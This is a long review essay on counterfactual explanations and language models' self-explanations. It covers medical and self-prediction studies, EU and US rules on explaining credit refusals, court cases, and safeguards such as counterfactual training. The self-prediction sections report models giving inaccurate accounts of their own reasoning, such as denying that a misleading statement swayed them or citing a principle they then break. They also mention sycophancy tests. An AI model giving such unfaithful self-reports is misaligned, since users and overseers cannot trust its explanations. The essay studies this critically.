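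One of the prompts told the model to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. In the published results, averaged over all models and both tasks, the share of edits in passages that people had marked as evidence rose from 40 to 46 per cent with this prompt, while the success rate rose only from 62 to 63 per cent. On average, then, the explanations looked more like human reasoning but were not noticeably more valid. Kalyvas and colleagues write that the prompt lowers faithfulness, but compared with the plain prompt, it does so mainly for the three largest Qwen models.

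### Right answers, invalid counterfactuals

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After answering a question, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct. It then answered the changed case.

In one question, a patient weighing 50 kilograms needed 1,500 units of a blood thinner. A model had to edit the question so that its answer became 3,000 units. It doubled the patient's weight, and its answer changed as required. Another question asked which biopsy finding was most specific to a man's bowel disease. A model had to edit this question to change its answer, and it changed the patient's sex to female. An automated judge gave the edit full marks for plausibility, but the model's answer stayed the same.

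| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

Only 228 of the 900 counterfactuals (25 per cent) were valid, but the test was stricter than usual. Each counterfactual had to change the answer to the specified one, and the edit had to be realistic and small. In another 175 cases, the answer changed but the model had altered too much. Counting these as valid would raise the rate to 45 per cent. The researchers also always specified the first other option on the list as the new answer, and perhaps no small change could have made it correct.

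Deb Purkayastha and colleagues distinguish a valid counterfactual from a faithful explanation, one whose cited facts really support the model's current answer. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. They measured only validity, so their results do not show that the models' ordinary explanations were unfaithful. No clinicians checked the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgements.

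They also added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to each case, which changed the answer in 20.3 per cent of comparisons. A purely clinical explanation would not reveal such an influence. But the added sentence sometimes contradicted the case, for example by introducing a 45-year-old white man when the case described a 25-year-old woman. The medical models' answers were also partly random, so race and sex cannot explain every change.

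### Can models predict what would change their answers?

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on questions about their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer to a simple maths problem, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Yet when asked whether the statement would change their answer, both said it would not.

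In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours two people needed for a jigsaw puzzle and told to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It ignored that instruction and answered one hour every time. But when asked which part of the prompt mattered most, it chose the instruction, which sounds reasonable. Removing the instruction left the answer unchanged, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60.

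Zeng and colleagues scored each model by how much better it predicted its own behaviour than a simple rule did, such as always giving the most common answer. The best average was 0.147. They compare this with a maximum of 1, but a model can reach 1 only where the simple rule scores 0. If the rule scores 0.8, perfect predictions would add only 0.2. The result is therefore better than the comparison with 1 suggests, though the examples show that even strong models make basic mistakes.

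Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, such as whether they gave in when a user disagreed. The correlation was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test items. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

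Training can improve such predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the results of experiments in which an automated researcher edited prompts and measured the effects. The models became better at predicting how edits would affect their answers, even for kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. But a different model trained on the same results predicted the effects equally well, so the improvement did not depend on special access to the model's own workings.

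Training models to write better free-text explanations had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to other language models, which had to predict the effect of edits. Weak predictors did better with the explanations, but strong ones did worse because the explanations contained specific, confident counterfactuals that were often wrong.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

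The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets covering health, business and ethics. Five language models, including some of the 18, saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The measure was

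> share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent, the gain is 7 of a possible 25 points, or 28 per cent.

Explanations from each of the 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 36.5 per cent of the possible gain. The average benefit was largest for predictions of diabetes (42.8 per cent of the possible gain) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6 per cent).

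However, all five predictors got the answer wrong for about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, and for around 7 per cent with the most capable models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle was a respectable reason for the first decision, but the model did not follow it in the second.

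A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of another model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the possible gain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which the studies of self-prediction generally did not find. But the advantage may not require such knowledge. A model that generally treats age as important for heart disease will tend both to mention age and to use it, even without access to how it reached a particular answer.

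The predictors were language models, so the experiment does not show how well people would predict from the same explanations. The test cases came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features, which keeps them realistic but can hide a flaw like the one in the bank's model F. Since nearly all real applicants list one phone number, a predictor given an explanation that mentions only income would predict F's decisions almost as well as G's.

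### What carries over from tabular models

A valid, realistic counterfactual from a language model is still only one of many, and the others may reveal a flaw that this one does not. With text, there are far more possible edits. The language model can write a realistic case itself, so a separate surrogate model is no longer necessary. But being able to write a realistic patient history does not show that the model uses the right parts of that history to make a diagnosis.

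A language model may claim to have made the smallest change that would change its answer, but this does not rule out a smaller one, as a search for the nearest counterfactual would. Testing the counterfactual once may not establish that it is valid either, since many language models can give different answers to the same input.

Adding a search can restore part of the guarantee. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model write a counterfactual for a separate classifier, test it, and revise it until the prediction changed or the attempts ran out. With Qwen3-32B writing the counterfactuals and receiving written feedback after each failure, this changed the classifier's prediction on 98 per cent of film reviews, compared with 68 per cent for a single-prompt method. When the task was to edit the first of two sentences so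 that their logical relation changed, the rate rose only from 45 per cent with the single prompt to 60 per cent with repeated revision.

A language model can also test its own counterfactuals. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes letting the model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself, so that it can observe the answer instead of guessing it.

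### Chatbots that pass on counterfactuals

A language model can also help people use counterfactuals that explain a different model's predictions. In *Show Me How*, a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo explained a neural network that predicted heart disease. DiCE generated the counterfactuals, and the chatbot turned them into advice and answered questions. The 34 lay participants had to find the reasons for a patient's risk score, find ways to lower it and test the effect of a particular change. Depending on the task, 82 to 94 per cent succeeded.

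The 14 participants with little experience of chatbots did worse on the tasks than the other 20, but rated their trust in the chatbot about as highly. Of these less experienced users, 29 per cent used the charts to check its advice, compared with 65 per cent of the experienced users. One participant trusted the application because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it". These are only indirect signs of overreliance, because the researchers did not test whether people accepted wrong predictions, and no comparison group used the counterfactuals without the chatbot.

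The study's design guidelines also show how making advice to patients more helpful can conceal a bad model. They recommend rules that remove illogical counterfactuals, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less to avoid diabetes. No patient should receive that advice, but if the counterfactual is valid, the model predicts a lower risk if the patient exercises less, and a doctor deciding whether to trust the model would need to know this.

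*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how much people relied on an AI system. According to *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), its 306 participants worked on loan applications. People who could ask questions about the explanations understood the system better and trusted it more than people who saw the explanations on a dashboard. Both groups clearly relied on the system too much, and overreliance was greater when a language model ran the conversation. He et al. suggest that the explanations made people think they understood the system more deeply than they did.

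## Legal duties, deployed systems and research practice

The law often obliges a lender to explain why it refused someone credit. European and American rules call for explanations that are understandable and describe the decision truthfully. Where the rules also call for evidence that the model predicts well, that evidence goes to someone other than the applicant.

### European data protection law

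The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22 entitles the person to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its non-binding preamble.

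The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute in favour of such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts. An explanation can evidently be simple and reassuring yet describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

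The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. If the actual profiling result differed from the one the company sent the customer, the company must explain the difference. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

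In the judgment, the Court said that for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but it leaves the decision to the national court, and the Court did not specify how many changes a company must describe. The Court also held that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The bank's flawed model F uses the number of phone numbers, so a letter that mentions only an income of 40 probably falls short of this standard, even though the counterfactual is valid.

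European law is therefore stricter than the usual technical requirements about what an explanation may leave out, but it is much less demanding about the quality of the model. The Court discussed only the accuracy of the customer's personal data, which she may check under a different part of Article 15. It did not require the company to disclose error rates or test results. The preamble says that companies should use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling and minimise the risk of errors, but this gives a refused customer no information to inspect.

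According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court decided in June 2026 that the general economic statistics a credit agency feeds into its algorithm are not personal data. Consumers therefore cannot demand these statistics under the general right of access to their own data. The court left open whether Article 15(1)(h) obliges the agency to disclose them as part of the logic involved.

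In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including to its provisions on automated decisions. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering the draft in August 2026.

### The AI Act: explanations first, accuracy later

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rest on the output of a listed "high-risk" system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

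The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses, counts credit scoring among these systems. It says the right also covers decisions a human makes with the help of AI, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR will probably remain the main route for fully automated refusals. The manual also notes that Article 86 doesn't specify in detail what a company must disclose.

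In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not move, and Article 86 follows that date:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
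| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The postponed requirements are those on model quality. According to the amending regulation, they are partly meant to tackle bias, unpredictable behaviour and "poor robustness or accuracy". On paper, a lender must therefore explain its model's decisions sixteen months before it must use a model that meets these standards.

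The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are among those postponed to December 2027, so it is unsettled whether anyone can rely on the right before then. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start, the amended Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this would let a bank keep using an older scoring system unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

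When the Act's quality requirements apply, developers must state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which go to the bank. Even then, the applicant will get an explanation of her own case but not the evidence of the system's accuracy.

### Reasons for credit denial in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before counterfactual explanations existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's notice to a refused applicant must state the specific principal reasons. Writing that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may therefore write only "income", which tells her less than a counterfactual would.

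In one respect, the commentary does the opposite of a plausibility filter. It requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, including all the principal ones, even if applicants cannot see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. If a model refuses people because of something absurd, the lender must include that reason in the notice.

However, the commentary also accepts methods of finding the principal reasons that can miss the absurdity. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose that the bank's model F refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and one phone number. She has 30 points for income and none for extra phone numbers. If one in a hundred of the people who just passed listed a second number, and the rest had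 an income of 40 and one number, the comparison is:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 39.9 | 9.9 |
| Extra phone numbers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The lender would report income and omit the phone numbers. Hardly any typical successful applicants have used the flaw, so comparing her with them hides it, and a plausibility filter hides it for the same reason.

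Regulation B also sets a standard for model quality. A scoring system counts as "demonstrably and statistically sound" only if the lender has validated it by accepted statistical methods and revalidates it periodically. The standard matters mainly for lenders who want to use applicants' age in the score, and the notice does not have to include the validation results.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. The 2022 circular said that lenders are not excused from this duty because an algorithm is too complicated to explain. The later one, published in the Federal Register in 2024, said that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons are inaccurate (CFPB, 2024). CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on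 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the later one among the affected documents. The withdrawals did not remove the duty in Regulation B to give specific reasons.

### The hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) argues that American adverse action notices and counterfactual explanations both pick out a few features and withhold the rest, and that both are useful only if several unstated assumptions hold.

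Counterfactual explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. A loan applicant cannot simply set her income to a given value. She may have to change jobs, and a model that rewards long employment could then score her lower. Methods for generating these explanations also compare the difficulty of changing different features by how the features vary in the data, which reveals little about how hard a change would be for her. The methods also don't account for the rest of her life, where a change that helps with the loan may hurt her.

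The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same, though retraining can easily change it. It assumes too that exceeding a recommended value never hurts. Someone who reads "income 40" will expect to be approved at 45, but a complex model might approve her at 40 and refuse her at 45. Finally, most counterfactuals describe a yes-or-no decision, which doesn't fit a bank that offers loans at many interest rates.

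Fixing these assumptions creates other problems. To give advice that suits an applicant, the bank must either guess what she wants or collect more information about her life, and both are in tension with the aim of respecting her autonomy. The bank also gains power over her by choosing which features to mention. If it discloses more to avoid this, it reveals more of its model.

In their original case for counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues argue that a person can contest a decision or change her behaviour without understanding how the model works internally. This answers the complaint that counterfactuals reveal only part of the model, as long as that part serves her purpose.

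For advice, that is often possible, and the bank can test some of the assumptions. For example, it can check whether its model approves everyone who resembles the applicant and has an income above 40. Contesting a decision is harder, because the bank or its method may leave out the fact she needs. Barocas and colleagues' point about the power to choose is therefore more damaging than their points about advice, since a bank can improve its advice with better methods.

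### What is known about deployed systems

Most evidence about the explanations companies give real applicants comes from complaints, regulators and courts. The best-documented cases are from Germany and Austria and concern explanations that were missing, false or too vague.

datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes two decisions from September 2025. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had answered questions about automated credit card refusals with boilerplate. In Austria, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority found that no human had been involved. It reprimanded the supplier for its lack of transparency, and prohibited the agency from scoring this customer for automated decisions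 without the customer's consent.

In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden issued the most detailed order on what an explanation must contain, as reported in PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a loan applicant a score of 85.96 per cent. The bank treated this as a significantly increased to high risk and refused a €5,000 loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. The court found that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the score, explain how changes in the data would have altered it, and say why the kinds of data it used help to predict creditworthiness. The last duty comes closest to requiring evidence about the model, but a company can give a plausible reason why a factor should predict repayment without showing how well the score predicts it. The court allowed an appeal.

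The applicant had asked for the explanation in August 2018, more than seven years earlier, so anything SCHUFA eventually discloses will come too late to help the applicant get that loan.

SCHUFA has announced a new score that uses 12 factors instead of more than 250 and that consumers can calculate themselves from published points. PwC Legal lists "influenceability" among the principles behind it, which resembles the requirement of actionability, although one of the factors is the consumer's age. Because anyone can work out every counterfactual from the points, the agency can no longer choose a reassuring one, but the points don't show how often the score is wrong.

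The privacy campaign group noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people for information from the credit agency CRIF, and said the agency's explanations were often cursory or inadequate. But noyb is a critic of the industry, and people who join such a campaign are not a random sample of consumers.

None of these cases shows that a realistic counterfactual led someone to trust a bad model. They were unlikely to, because complaints come from people who are dissatisfied with an explanation. An applicant who finds "income 40" convincing has no reason to complain, even if the model refused her on absurd grounds. Complaint records will therefore tend to miss the harm that most worries the critics.

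Interviews with practitioners published in 2020 suggest that applicants seldom saw such explanations at the time. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues spoke to about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Most of the explanation tools in use were for engineers debugging models, not for the people the models affected. The interviews predate the recent European rulings, which may have changed this.

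How people respond to counterfactual explanations from deployed lending models is largely unknown. The court cases and interviews provide little evidence on this, and the participants in the experiments on trust and reliance were not waiting for a real loan. A field study would have to follow refused applicants and record what they concluded about the model, whether they contested the decision and what happened when they reapplied.

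### How researchers evaluate their methods

Research papers are a poor substitute for this missing evidence, since few of them involve users of any kind. The figure of 7 per cent that Röber and colleagues cite for counterfactual methods comes from Delaney and colleagues (2023). In an earlier survey of 100 methods, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) found that researchers had tested 21 per cent of them on users. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a user test.

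A newer count, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), covers explainable AI as a whole. A keyword search identified 18,254 papers, of which 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation. Of those 253, 128 reported a human study, or 0.7 per cent of the total. This percentage probably understates how often explanations are tested with people, because a keyword search can miss studies and many papers that mention explainability do not propose a method of explanation. It is also not comparable with the figures for counterfactual methods, so it does not show that testing has become rarer.

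The quality of the tests is also a problem. Hardly any of the user evaluations draw on the social sciences, according to a 2024 review by Rong and colleagues that Röber and colleagues cite.

Most papers rely instead on benchmark data, which can make a method look closer to real use than it is. German Credit, for example, appears in several computational studies of counterfactuals. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, traced it to a bank's records from 1973 to 1975 and found serious errors in how the widely used version describes its features. The data cover 1,000 loans the bank granted, including 300 where the borrower did not keep to the contract. Researchers use these records to test explanations of refusals, although the records include no refused applicants.

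## Safeguards and how well they have been tested

A lender can explain every refusal as the law requires and still leave people with too high an opinion of its model. Critics argue that people shouldn't judge a model by how sensible its explanations are, and researchers have proposed safeguards against this. Some improve the model or make its rules readable, so that people don't have to infer from a sensible explanation that the model's rules are sensible. Others show how uncertain a prediction is or why it may be wrong, so that people don't trust it merely because it comes with a good explanation.

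### Training a model on its own counterfactuals

A plausibility filter hides an unrealistic counterfactual. Counterfactual training, which Altmeyer and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses it to correct the model. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw records at random. Give each one a random target class that differs from the network's current prediction, and pair it with a real record from that class.
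2. Starting from each drawn record, search for a counterfactual that the current network assigns to the target class.
3. Keep the counterfactuals that reach a set probability for the target class. Also keep an early version of each search result, from before any feature had changed by more than a small amount.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the training labels, gives the real records higher scores for the target class than the finished counterfactuals, and assigns the early versions to their original class.

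The early versions serve as adversarial examples, and they cost almost nothing because the search produces them anyway. The comparison between real records and finished counterfactuals adds this term to the training loss:

> E(x⁺ | y⁺) − E(x′ | y⁺)

Here E is the energy (the negative of the network's score for the target class), x⁺ is the real record, and x′ is the counterfactual. Lowering this term raises the score of the real record and lowers the score of the counterfactual.

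For a model that adds up weighted features, the term changes the weights for the target class in proportion to x⁺ − x′. Suppose the bank's flawed model F refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and one phone number, and the search finds that a second number would get her the loan. If the real record belongs to a borrower with an income of 45 and one number, the difference is

> x⁺ − x′ = (45 − 30, 1 − 2) = (15, −1)

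The update raises the weight of income and lowers the weight of phone numbers, which brings F closer to the sound model G. If a plausibility filter had replaced the counterfactual with "income 40", the difference would have been (5, 0), and the weight of phone numbers would have stayed the same.

This fits the results Altmeyer and colleagues got when they tried three search methods during training. REVISE, which uses a surrogate model, typically gave the worst results, and ECCCo, which doesn't use one, generally gave the best.

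The method can correct F because hardly any real borrower lists two phone numbers. It would help less with a model that denies people loans because of their race, since a counterfactual that changes only race can look like a real borrower. Developers can declare such features unchangeable, and the training then ignores differences in them when it compares counterfactuals with real records. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under strict assumptions about the data, this makes a linear classifier less sensitive to an unchangeable feature relative to others. They warn that other features may carry the same information.

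### Mixed results, including for accuracy

Altmeyer and colleagues compared networks trained this way with ordinarily trained ones on four artificial and five real data sets, using ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals. Implausibility, measured as the average distance from real records, fell by 15.6 per cent on average. Much of this came from the artificial data, and the average fall for the five real data sets was only 7.6 per cent.

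They used a second measure, which compares the distribution of all the counterfactuals with that of the real records. Unlike average distance, it does not improve when counterfactuals cluster in the middle of a class. The table shows the changes for the real data sets. The protected feature was age or, for the digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels. The last two columns come from searches without protected features.

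| Data set | Implausibility, average distance | Implausibility, distribution | Cost of recourse with protected features | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary training | Valid counterfactuals, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | no significant change | −34% | no significant change | 99% | 68% |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
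| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST (digits) | −6% | no significant change | +35% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for implausibility and cost cover only valid counterfactuals. On the Adult and credit card data, the search failed much more often after counterfactual training, so the averages for networks trained with and without it cover different cases. Altmeyer and colleagues expected some failures, because the method removes low-cost but unrealistic ways to flip a decision, and they say longer searches would succeed more often.

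The results of protecting age are hard to reconcile with the idea behind it. If a model depends less on age, people should be able to reverse its decisions with smaller changes to other features. On Give Me Some Credit, the required changes shrank by 66 per cent although the network's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit card data, sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but the required changes grew by 18 per cent. Altmeyer and colleagues think they grew because realistic counterfactuals require larger changes. They suggest several possible reasons for the higher sensitivity on Give Me Some Credit, including a poor choice of reference point for the measure.

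Accuracy on ordinary test records hardly changed on most data sets but fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit, the data set where recourse became easiest. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network's accuracy there came partly from meaningless associations, because that accuracy dropped especially fast under adversarial attack. But an association that improves predictions for new borrowers is useful to a lender as long as those borrowers resemble the earlier ones.

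Counterfactual training most clearly improved robustness. Under two standard attacks, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while networks trained this way remained much more accurate. Simpler methods can provide part of the benefit. On both credit data sets, the full method did not make counterfactuals more plausible than versions that used only the adversarial examples or only the comparison with real records.

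### Does training on a measure weaken it as a test?

Realistic ECCCo counterfactuals are informative about an ordinary network because nobody trained it to have them. Counterfactual training optimizes for them directly, and Altmeyer and colleagues then test the network with the same kind of search. A network trained this way could have realistic counterfactuals under ECCCo but keep its flaws in regions that ECCCo seldom reaches.

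Some results are evidence against such a narrow effect. The final tests used records held back from training and five different strengths of ECCCo's energy penalty. The attacks were also not counterfactual searches. But training had included adversarial examples, so robustness to attack is not fully independent evidence either. A better test would use a search method that was absent from training and check the model's accuracy on real but unusual applicants.

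Training a model to meet a requirement on explanations does not necessarily improve the model. Altmeyer and colleagues describe an earlier method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that trains models so that people are very likely to have a way to reverse a refusal. The method deliberately makes the model susceptible to certain changes that lead to approval. This makes actionable advice easier to find but adds no information about who will repay.

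Counterfactual training makes a sensible explanation better evidence of a sensible model, at least for flaws that show up in unrealistic records. But the tests involved only models. Also, a reader who doesn't know how the bank trained its model can't tell that model's explanations from filtered ones.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should be made with interpretable models, whose workings people can read, rather than with black boxes explained afterwards. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) draw on this argument in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Tools that explain a finished black box are separate from it, so they may misrepresent how it works. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short set of rules, which developers can make consistent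 with expert knowledge of the subject.

If the bank published F as a table of points, anyone could see that each extra phone number earns ten points, without having to infer how the model works from a few explanations. But a readable model can still predict badly, and users need test results to find out whether it does.

Readable rules helped the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, who seldom trusted the biased bail model once they had seen the rules. But in Xuan and colleagues' study, about half of the people who saw a model's own formula or decision tree misread it. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that people without technical training may not understand interpretable models, and they recommend using counterfactuals to explain these models too.

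How much accuracy a lender loses by using an interpretable model depends on the data. Sokol and colleagues cite research in which interpretable models tended to do best on structured data, such as the tables of income and debt that lenders use, but they note that this finding is open to challenge. They also mention that many different models often predict about equally well. If so, a lender may find an interpretable one among them.

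An interpretable model can lose much accuracy if its form doesn't suit the data. Fokkema and colleagues showed this kind of mismatch when they used logistic regression on data where one class surrounds the other. A small decision tree could enclose the inner class in a box and still be readable. A lender can measure the loss of accuracy by training the best interpretable model and the best black box it can on its own records, then comparing their errors on the same test data.

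A hospital or bank may depend on an older system that it can't replace with an interpretable model, and Sokol and colleagues consider explanations added afterwards largely unavoidable in such cases. A readable formula is also harder to build for images and free text, because individual pixels and words mean much less than an income or a debt. Even a simple model is a black box to the applicant if its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the model, as SCHUFA plans to do with its new credit score, would solve that problem.

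### Telling people how uncertain the model is

A counterfactual usually gives only the model's decision, but it could also indicate how uncertain that decision is and why. Sokol and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as with a coin toss, and collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more records can reduce it.

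They estimate both with an ensemble of networks:

> total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction
>
> aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions
>
> epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

With two possible outcomes, entropy ranges from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose that two networks estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, and that only the first has learned to reward extra phone numbers:

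| Applicant | First network | Second network | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline income, one phone number | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Low income, several phone numbers | 99% | 1% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The average is the same for both applicants, but the bank can tell only from the second result that its networks disagree because they were trained on too few such cases.

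Sokol and colleagues built a counterfactual method on these measures. The search raises the probability of the target class to 50 per cent while keeping epistemic uncertainty low in the surrounding area, and from then on it also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. A second version also keeps the counterfactual close to the original record. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) had already used low epistemic uncertainty as a substitute for realism. This removes the need for a separate generative model, so the realism has to come from the classifiers.

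But like a plausibility filter, a search that avoids epistemic uncertainty will avoid applications with several phone numbers. To expose F, the bank would have to show the uncertain counterfactual and label it as uncertain. Sokol and colleagues see value in explanations that range from plausible to implausible, because these can tell people something new and counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs.

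Sokol and colleagues tested their method on nine tabular data sets with ensembles of 20 networks. The version that included distance was competitive with four existing methods, including DiCE and FACE, on six common scores. These scores measure the explanations, not whether uncertainty exposes a bad model. They themselves criticise their field for evaluating explanations separately from model quality.

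Uncertainty estimates can also share the model's flaws. A linear model's confidence rises with a record's distance from the decision boundary, even in regions where the model had no training data. If F's score determined its confidence, F would have higher confidence for an applicant with an income of 20 and five phone numbers, who scores 60, than for one with an income of 45 and one number, who scores 45. An ensemble doesn't help either if every network in it has learned to give higher scores for more phone numbers, because their predictions will then agree.

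Experiments with people have not yet shown that information about uncertainty prevents overreliance. Le and colleagues did not test the effect on decisions. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) also found gains in understanding and trust, but left that effect to later research.

*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested explanations that traced large forecasting errors to unusual values in the data. The explanations helped people understand the errors but had no effect on their trust, their support for deploying the model or their view of its performance. For further research, the paper suggests that a model could decline to make a prediction when a record is too unusual. The bank could then pass an application with three phone numbers to a member of staff. This would keep the bank from trusting predictions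 for unusual applications just because it trusts those for ordinary ones, however people interpreted the explanations.

### Showing several counterfactuals, including strange ones

Showing more than one counterfactual makes it harder to mistake a single sensible change for a full account of the model. Suppose that, for refused applicants, each unfiltered counterfactual for F has a 60 per cent chance of mentioning phone numbers. A loan officer who sees one of them has a 40 per cent chance of missing the flaw. With three independent counterfactuals, the chance falls to

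> 0.4³ = 0.064

or about 6 per cent. This works only if the bank allows unrealistic counterfactuals and does not select them after seeing the results.

A laboratory study with 112 people, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, tested the effect of showing several counterfactuals about a loan application. People who saw several understood the explanations better and were more satisfied than people who saw only one. The study also tested features that help users compare counterfactuals, because too many at once can confuse people. It measured understanding and satisfaction, but applicants can be satisfied with several explanations even when the model is bad.

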